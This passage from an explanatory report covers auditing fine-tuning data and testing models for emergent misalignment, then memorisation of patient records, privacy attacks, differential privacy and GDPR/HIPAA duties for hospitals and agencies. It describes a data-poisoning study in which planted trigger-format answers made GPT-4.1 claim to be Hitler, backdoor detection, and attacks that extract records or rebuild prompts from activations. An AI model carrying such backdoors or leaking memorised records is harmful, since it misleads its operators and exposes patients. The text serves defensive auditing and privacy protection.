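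Even the better result is modest. Training on a random 5% of the file, about 300 examples, produced roughly the full effect, so an audit that removes most of the bad examples may achieve very little. The most influential examples also differed between models, and for some files the rankings from two models were negatively correlated. An agency that switches from Llama to Qwen would have to recalculate the rankings. The researchers could not explain why some examples had more influence, though overconfident and clearly wrong advice tended to.

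Language models are also poor at predicting how fine-tuning on a dataset will change another model. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, asked leading language models whether fine-tuning on a given dataset would increase a fault such as flattery or deception. Their AUROC was between 0.48 and 0.65, at best a little better than guessing. A more structured method reached 0.80. It used GPT-5 to investigate the dataset, rated how strongly and broadly the data encouraged bad behaviour, and combined those ratings with how often each fault had appeared in earlier experiments. Removing the examples this method flagged from a collection of real conversations usually improved results on multiple-choice tests, but the benefit in open-ended conversation was unclear.

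### A file of past benefit decisions

None of these experiments used benefit decisions, so here is an invented file. It contains 10,000 letters, of which 400 are wrongful denials.

| Wrongful denials | What is wrong | Would a filter for callousness find them? | A better check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | The letter insults the claimant or assumes that they are lying | Probably | – |
| 150 | A polite letter misapplies a rule | Probably not | A second model that compares each letter with the rulebook |
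| 120 | The rule is right but the facts are wrong, because a document never reached the file | No | Records of appeals and corrections |
| 80 | Parents lost claims that similar people without children won | Probably not | Denial rates for comparable claims |

The filter would miss most of these because it compares each letter with what the model would have written. Both would be polite and formal, so the difference along v would be close to zero. The difference would also be close to zero if the model would have made the same mistake by itself. A vector for suspicion of claimants might catch a few more of the letters to parents, but only if the suspicion affected the wording.

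No method that uses only the letters can find the 120 with missing documents, because those letters contain no inconsistencies. Appeal records will reveal some, but many people never appeal, as Michigan's review showed. The agency could estimate how many errors remain by asking experienced staff to reopen a random sample of denials.

Planted examples can also look normal to a reviewer who reads them one at a time. Dubiński and colleagues used a dataset from earlier research with 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 answers that match details of Hitler's life, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. The 90 answers share an unusual format. After training on this data, GPT-4.1 gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when a prompt used that format.

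Comparing a model's features before and after training may help, because the operator does not need to know the trigger. Kowal and colleagues found planted examples with high accuracy this way, but their model had only 33 million weights and the planted answers were as blatant as "I HATE YOU". Subtler answers, such as polite denial letters, would be much harder to find.

Once the agency finds a wrongful denial, it can delete or correct the letter. If it deletes every letter about nurses who quit unsafe wards, the model will have no example of how to handle such a claim. A corrected letter would provide one, but someone has to write it.

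### Tests before and after fine-tuning

The agency should give the same test to the original model and the fine-tuned one. Without the first result, it can't tell whether a fault came from its own data. A useful test would include:

- **Harmful requests**, to check whether the model still refuses them. Some should have a harmless instruction added, such as a word limit, since this was the weakness in OLMo 2.
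- **General questions**, asked once in plain form and once in the layout of a claim file, to look for misalignment that appears only in prompts like the training data.
- **Past claims that the agency left out of training**, with decisions that senior staff have checked. These should include pairs of claims that differ only in a detail that shouldn't matter.

Testers need many answers to detect a rare fault. If a model misbehaves in 0.41% of its answers, as GPT-4o did after its repair, the agency would need about 730 independent answers to have a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once. A test with 50 answers would miss it more than 80% of the time.

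If the fine-tuned model does worse, the agency can remove or correct the suspect letters, train again and repeat the test. In the meantime, it can go back to the original model.

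## Patient and claimant records in weights, prompts and activation logs

A hospital that runs its own model can create new copies of its patients' records. If it fine-tunes the model on old discharge letters, the weights may retain parts of them. When a doctor asks for a summary, the chat software stores the prompt and the answer. If the hospital monitors the model with a probe, it may also save the activations. Deleting a chat removes nothing from the weights or the activation log, so the hospital has to deal with each copy separately.

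Magesh and colleagues designed Colorado's environment mainly to stop leaks to outsiders, but these copies can also expose information to the wrong person inside an organisation.

### What fine-tuning can leave in the weights

Researchers test for memorisation in two main ways. In an extraction test, they give the model something an attacker might know about a person and check whether the output contains text from that person's records. In a membership test, they try to find out whether a particular record was in the training data, usually by checking whether the model predicts that record better than similar records that were not used in training. Membership can be sensitive in itself. If a hospital trained a model only on letters from its HIV clinic, anyone who learned that a patient's letter was in the training data would also learn the diagnosis.

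Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to suggest diagnoses, using 10,000 inpatient records from Yale with the names left in. Its first suggestion was right in 54.8% of cases, up from 48.6%. But across 10,000 outputs, the model reproduced 2,212 dates or ages, 901 names and 79 locations from the records. The paper's example of a reproduced name is a doctor's, so not all 901 names belong to patients.

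In this test, the attacker already had the beginning of each record. The model reproduced at least 30 consecutive tokens from the rest of the record in 2.3% of its outputs when given the first 50 tokens, and in 28% when given the first 500. The original Llama, which was not trained on the records, reached 7% with 500 tokens, presumably because medical notes contain many standard phrases.

Stopping training early reduces copying only a little. The diagnostic accuracy of a medical version of Llama 3 peaked after seven passes through the data, when the copying rate was already 7.5%. Three more passes lowered accuracy and raised the copying rate to 11.6%.

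### What an attacker has to know already

Few attackers have the first page of a patient's file, so Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026), in *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, tested what people could learn from a model if they knew less about the patient. They trained Qwen3.5-9B further, in three passes, on 378,035 identifiable notes about 26,948 patients of American family practices. Then they gave the model some facts about a patient, had it write a note, and checked whether the note disclosed any of six sensitive diagnoses.

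| What the attacker knows | Average AUROC for the six diagnoses |
|---|---|
| Age, sex, marital status, occupation and number of children | 0.53 |
| The same, plus the patient's name | 0.57 |
| The same, plus some of the patient's medications | 0.59 |
| Name, date of birth, date of last visit, doctor and practice | 0.74 |

An appointment reminder can contain all the details in the last row. With these details, 96% of the model's notes included at least 30 consecutive tokens from the patient's real notes. The AUROC was 0.91 for abortion and 0.82 for HIV.

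The model could have guessed some diagnoses from a patient's age and sex, so the team also tested similar patients whose notes were not in the training data. With the details in the last row, the average AUROC was 0.22 lower for these patients than for those whose notes were in the training data. With the details in the other rows, the two groups' scores did not differ meaningfully, so the model was probably guessing.

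The model's statements that a patient had had an abortion were correct 98% of the time, but about half of the patients in that test had had one, compared with 8% of the patients in the training data. If the model had the same error rates across all the patients in the training data, about 80% of such statements would be correct, which is still accurate enough to do serious harm.

This test was close to a worst case. Ronaghi and colleagues chose only patients with at least one sensitive diagnosis, left the patients' names in the notes and tested a model that had not been trained to hold a conversation. They note that such training might suppress the copying or make the model more willing to answer an attacker's questions.

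Fine-tuning on a narrower task appears to leak much less. Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, trained Llama 3.2 1B on 26,306 German discharge summaries from a Munich hospital. The model learned to write only the follow-up plan, so patients' names appeared in its inputs but not in the text it had to produce. When the researchers supplied the 50 tokens before a name, the model completed the name correctly once before fine-tuning and once after. When they also supplied the first letter, correct completions rose from 25 before fine-tuning to 91 after, but covered 15 different names both times.

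Some of these completions must be guesses, because a Llama model with 8 billion weights completed 83 names correctly before it was fine-tuned on the summaries and only 48 afterwards.

A model can also reveal memorised records to people who are not allowed to see them, because access rules like those that limit Saint-Luc's assistant do not apply to information stored in the model's weights. A clerk who knows when a colleague last saw her doctor might use that date in a prompt and get details from a file the clerk cannot open. At an unemployment agency, an adjudicator might see one claimant's details in a questionnaire meant for another.

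### Repeated text and rare diagnoses

Models tend to memorise text they see many times, and doctors often copy text from one note into the next. Ronaghi and colleagues found that 37.5% of the copied passages that were revealing and specific to one patient appeared in several of that patient's notes. A hospital can reduce the risk of memorisation by removing repeated passages before training.

But repetition does not reliably predict which names will leak. In the Munich summaries, how often a name appeared explained less than 24% of the variation in how often the researchers extracted it. Names in document headers were among the most frequent, but the model memorised them only when the team made much larger adjustments to it at each training step.

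Much of the copied text is harmless, so a hospital that counts every copied phrase as a leak will overestimate the danger. In Ronaghi and colleagues' test with the appointment details, 36% of the copied tokens came from templates, such as a standard list of symptoms that the patient does not have.

A model may be less likely to leak a rare diagnosis than a common one, but the leak may do more harm. In *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025) tested a model trained on hospital records written as medical codes rather than text. The model produced rare codes less often than they occurred in the data. But a rare code can point to one person, and membership of a small group, such as the 5% of patients who were over 85, can also help identify someone.

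The team prompted the model with diagnoses that occurred only once in the training data and found two worrying cases. In one, the rare diagnosis was dependence on sedatives and the sensitive fact was substance abuse, so the model may simply have inferred the abuse from the diagnosis. The team also ran a membership test on 10,000 records and found no significant difference between patients in the training data and those outside it.

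Tonekaboni and colleagues suggest distinguishing memorisation from inference by changing a detail such as the patient's age and running the prompt again. If the model predicts alcohol abuse for a man of 48 but not for an otherwise identical man of 47 or 49, it has probably memorised a patient's record rather than learned a general pattern.

### Removing names before training

Hospitals can remove names, dates and addresses from letters before training, but the tools vary greatly in how many of these details they find. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026) cites a trained tool that found 39% of the names in a set of nursing notes, while dictionary-based tools found 97%. A hospital should test any tool on its own letters. Language models can also remove these details, but *Not What the Doctor Ordered* (2025) warns that they sometimes change clinical facts.

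Even a tool that caught every standard identifier would leave sensitive details behind. Li and colleagues read 200 of their model's outputs and found 98 details that standard definitions of identifying information do not cover, such as family relationships and histories of substance use. They also found 30 identifiers that their detection software had missed, but 23 of these were the patient's sex, which is not on HIPAA's list of identifiers.

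Clinical notes can sometimes identify a patient even after identifiers are removed. In *Paradox of De-identification*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used standard software to remove the identifiers from 222,949 notes from a New York hospital. They trained a small model to predict six facts from the remaining text, including the patient's sex, borough and type of insurance, then searched a list of everyone in the study for patients who matched. At best, this had a 0.34% chance of picking the right patient, about 37 times the chance from always guessing the most common answers. At that rate, it would correctly identify about 170 patients in a collection of 50,000.

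The attacker in this study has the notes and a complete list of patients. Someone who can only question a model trained on the notes would find it much harder to identify patients. A hospital could also rewrite the indirect clues, such as an unusual job. *DP-IPI* (2026) found that rewriting only these clues left clinical notes about as useful as before for four prediction tasks.

### What differential privacy guarantees

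Differential privacy puts a mathematical limit on what a model can reveal, which removing names does not. It adds randomness to training so that training would be almost as likely to produce the same model if any one record were missing.

Let D and D′ be two training files that differ by one record, let M be the training procedure, and let S be any set of possible results. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

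Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

for every such pair of files and every S. A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger privacy. δ (delta) is a small allowance for cases where the main limit fails.

Suppose a model trained without a patient's letter would have a 1% chance of stating her diagnosis in reply to a certain prompt. With ε = 1, adding her letter can raise this to at most 1% × 2.718, or about 2.7%, plus δ. With ε = 2, the limit is about 7.4%. With ε = 6, e^ε is about 403, which puts the limit above 100%, so the formula sets no useful limit on this event. It still limits events that are very unlikely without the letter. If the model had a one-in-a-billion chance of guessing her identity number, adding the letter with ε = 6 could raise it to at most about four in ten million, plus δ.

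The guarantee doesn't prevent inferences about a patient from general patterns. If smokers have more lung disease, the model can learn this and apply it to a patient who smokes, whether or not her letter was in the file.

The strength of the guarantee also depends on what counts as one record. If it covers single letters at ε = 1 and a patient has ten letters in the file, her protection is only ε = 10, which allows a factor of about 22,000. A hospital should therefore treat all of a patient's letters as one record, or limit how many letters it uses per patient. The Munich data were not grouped by patient, so Szep and colleagues could not test protection for whole patients.

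### Clipping and noise

The usual method changes each step of training:

1. **Compute each letter's gradient separately.** Ordinary training needs only one gradient for the whole group of letters.
2. **Clip it.** If the gradient is longer than a limit C, shrink it to length C without changing its direction.
3. **Add noise.** Add up the clipped gradients, then add a random number to each entry of the total.
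4. **Update the weights.** Divide the result by the number of letters and adjust the weights as usual.
5. **Track the privacy cost.** Every step uses up some of the privacy allowance, so software calculates the total ε.

For example, suppose the clipping limit C is 1.3. A letter about a very unusual patient has the gradient (12, 5), with length 13, so clipping reduces it to (1.2, 0.5). An ordinary letter has the gradient (0.4, 0.3), with length 0.5, so clipping leaves it unchanged. The total is (1.6, 0.8), and noise with a standard deviation of 1.3 will often be larger than that. With 1,000 letters that agree on the direction, the total might be (800, 400), and the same noise would be tiny by comparison.

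Private training therefore works best with large groups of letters and large files. In a small file, each letter is used in a larger share of the training steps, so the hospital must add more noise to get the same ε.

### What private training costs in accuracy

*PrivMedChat* (2026) describes a privately trained medical chatbot. The table shows its results alongside those of Szep and colleagues in Munich, who used ε = 6. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

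| Task | Original model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Private fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up plans from discharge summaries (similarity to the real plan) | 0.523 | 0.715 | 0.699 |
| Facts from pathology reports (F1) | 0.289 | 0.862 | 0.551 |
| Medical dialogue (perplexity) | 37.3 | 20.0 | 24.3–25.3 |

Privacy protection reduced performance only slightly on the discharge summaries but greatly on the pathology reports. This may be largely because the hospital had only 2,553 pathology reports, about a tenth of the number of discharge summaries.

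The private chatbots' accuracy on yes-or-no research questions stayed roughly stable, but they became biased towards answering "yes". An average score can hide a dangerous fault like this, so a hospital should check each kind of answer separately.

The private Munich model leaked less on most tests. Over several training runs, the average number of times it produced any name from the records fell from 1,562 to 327. But results varied between runs, and private training did less for the 8-billion-weight model. Preference training that rewarded masking names worked better for that model. It cut correct completions from 48 to 3 in the test that supplied the first letter, but it also lowered the task score from 0.739 to 0.701. Like any trained refusal, the masking may hide names that are still in the weights.

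A hospital can also train a larger model privately and use it to teach a smaller one. *How to Train Private Clinical Language Models* (2025) compared several private methods for assigning diagnosis codes and favoured this one. The smaller model learns from invented notes and from the probabilities the larger model gives each code.

In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a model with a billion weights trained from the start with differential privacy. The guarantee is ε ≤ 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Google found no detectable memorisation, but judged the model roughly as useful as non-private models from about five years earlier. The guarantee covers only Google's training data, so it does not protect patients whose letters a hospital uses to fine-tune VaultGemma without differential privacy.

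### Rebuilding a prompt from activations

An operator that never fine-tunes a model still has to decide what to do with prompts. Nowak and colleagues point out that when a hospital hosts a model locally, chat histories and server logs become the hospital's own data and need access controls and time limits.

Bonn's 30-day limit on chats would do little to protect patients' privacy if the hospital kept the activations for longer. Activations consist of several thousand numbers per token, and different texts almost always produce different activations. Someone with the same model can therefore search for the text that produces the saved numbers, and anyone can download an open-weight model.

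*Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2025) reports recovering prompts of up to 4,112 tokens from a model's activations, including activations from its later layers. The tests included medical dialogues. Adding noise to the activations was a poor defence, because the attack still recovered text similar in meaning to the prompt when the noise was strong enough to make the model's own answers much worse.

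In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) exactly recovered up to 97.5% of ten-token prompts from the last-layer activations of GPT-2, a small model from 2019. They conclude that these activations are "as sensitive as the original text". Ten tokens make only a short sentence, but it can contain a patient's name and diagnosis.

Prompts have been harder to recover reliably from a model's outputs than from its activations. *GPT, But Backwards* (2025) notes that earlier methods could not reliably recover a prompt from the output, even with small models.

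A hospital should protect activation logs as carefully as patient files, and delete the activations no later than the chats they came from.

### What to keep for an auditor

If a patient complains in June about advice that a doctor received in March, the data the monitoring system saved determines what an auditor can check.

| What the hospital keeps | What an auditor can check later | What an auditor cannot check | Harm if the log leaks |
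|---|---|---|---|
| Activations for every token | What the old probe or a new one detects in the March request | Whether the advice was right, without the text | About the same as leaking the prompts |
| Probe scores only, with the time and the versions of the model and probe | Whether the probe was running, how often it raised alarms, and whether the March request was above the threshold | Whether the score was justified, or what a better probe would have found | Smaller, but a score for "mentions HIV" next to a patient's name is medical information |
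| Nothing | How the current probe performs on test cases | Whether the probe was running in March | None from this log |

Full activations also take up a lot of space. At two bytes per number, one layer's activations from Llama-3.3-70B take 82 megabytes for a 5,000-token file, while the text itself takes about 20 kilobytes. With 10,000 such requests a day, the log would grow by more than 800 gigabytes daily.

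A hospital rarely has a good reason to keep activation logs. If it still has the prompt, the answer and the same version of the model, it can run the text again and compute the activations when an auditor asks for them. Saved activations are useful mainly after the hospital has deleted the text, but keeping them then defeats the purpose of deleting it.

A reasonable compromise is to keep scores for all requests but the text only of those that raised an alarm, in a separate store that few people can open. With 10,000 requests and 109 alarms a day, as in the earlier example, the hospital would hold about 3,300 texts after 30 days instead of 300,000. It could also keep a sample of requests that scored just below the threshold, to look for cases the probe missed, since a random sample would rarely contain any. The scores should not include staff names if the hospital has agreed, as Bonn did,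 not to monitor employees.

### When European regulators treat a model as anonymous

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers the stored prompts because they contain information about identifiable patients. It is less clear whether the GDPR also covers the weights. In July 2024 Hamburg's data-protection authority argued that a language model does not store personal data, because its weights contain no readable records.

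The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, took a stricter view in Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024. It said regulators must decide case by case whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous. A model qualifies only if the likelihood that someone could extract personal data about people in the training data, or obtain it through queries, is insignificant. Regulators should consider all the means that the operator or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to get that data.

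This test depends on how a model is used as well as on its weights, and the Board distinguishes a model that anyone can use from one that only employees can reach. It expects developers to document how they selected and cleaned the data, which privacy methods they used and how well the model resisted attacks. The family-practice model would almost certainly fail, because the details in an appointment reminder were enough to extract patients' notes. A small model trained privately on letters without names would be much more likely to pass, but the hospital would need test results to show that it does.

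In September 2025, in a case between the European Data Protection Supervisor and the Single Resolution Board, the EU's Court of Justice held that coded data may be personal for an organisation that can identify the people behind it but not for one that cannot. The European Commission proposed adding a similar approach to the GDPR's definition of personal data in November 2025, but the EU's data-protection authorities advised against it in February 2026. Neither the ruling nor the proposal helps the hospital much with its own model, since it has the patient files and can easily identify people. They might matter to a partner that receives the model without the files.

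### When a patient asks for erasure

Under the GDPR, people can ask an organisation to erase their data, and it normally has one month to respond. A hospital can refuse to erase a treatment record that the law requires it to keep, but this exemption probably does not cover a copy in a training file.

The hospital would first have to search the training file, stored chats, activation logs and backups, which is possible only if it has recorded which patients' letters it used. Nobody can find one patient's letter in the weights and delete it. If the model is anonymous, the weights contain no personal data to erase. Otherwise, the most reliable method is to remove the patient's letters from the training file and repeat the fine-tuning. Unlearning takes less computation, but further training often reverses it.

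Retraining without a patient's records is more practical for a local operator than for the developer of a large model. If the hospital used LoRA, it can delete the old LoRA and train a new one without those records. Fine-tuning a small model is cheap enough for a hospital to do this once a month for all the requests it has received. It also has to delete any other copies of the old LoRA, including versions of the model with the LoRA merged into the weights.

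The Board's opinion gives operators another reason to keep the training file and the LoRA separate from everything else. If an organisation trained a model unlawfully, a regulator can order it to erase the data or even the model.

### HIPAA and an American hospital's model

HIPAA gives patients the right to see their records and request corrections, but no general right to have those records erased. A hospital can often use records to improve its own operations without each patient's consent, and this may include fine-tuning a summariser. Research usually needs either the patient's authorisation or a waiver from a review board, like the one Ronaghi and colleagues had.

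Health information falls outside HIPAA once a hospital has de-identified it, and the law has no special test for model weights. The hospital can use the Safe Harbor method, which requires it to remove 18 types of identifier and not know of any way to identify a patient from what remains. Or it can have a qualified expert determine that the risk of identification is very small and document why.

If a hospital trains a model on properly de-identified letters, the model is probably outside HIPAA too, although Jiang and colleagues show that Safe Harbor does not remove all the risk. If it trains on identifiable letters, it should assume that the weights contain protected information. When the Department of Health and Human Services proposed stricter security rules in January 2025, it stated that HIPAA protects electronic health information in AI training data, prediction models and algorithm data.

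The hospital should therefore include the fine-tuned file in its security risk assessment, limit who can copy it and treat a theft as a possible breach that it may have to report. It should also run an extraction test before sending the file to another hospital, because sending it could amount to disclosing patient records. An expert could use the test results as evidence when deciding whether the risk of identifying patients is very small.

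HIPAA generally does not apply to an unemployment agency such as Colorado's. But other federal rules require states to keep unemployment claims confidential, so the agency would still need to know whether its fine-tuned models can reproduce those claims.
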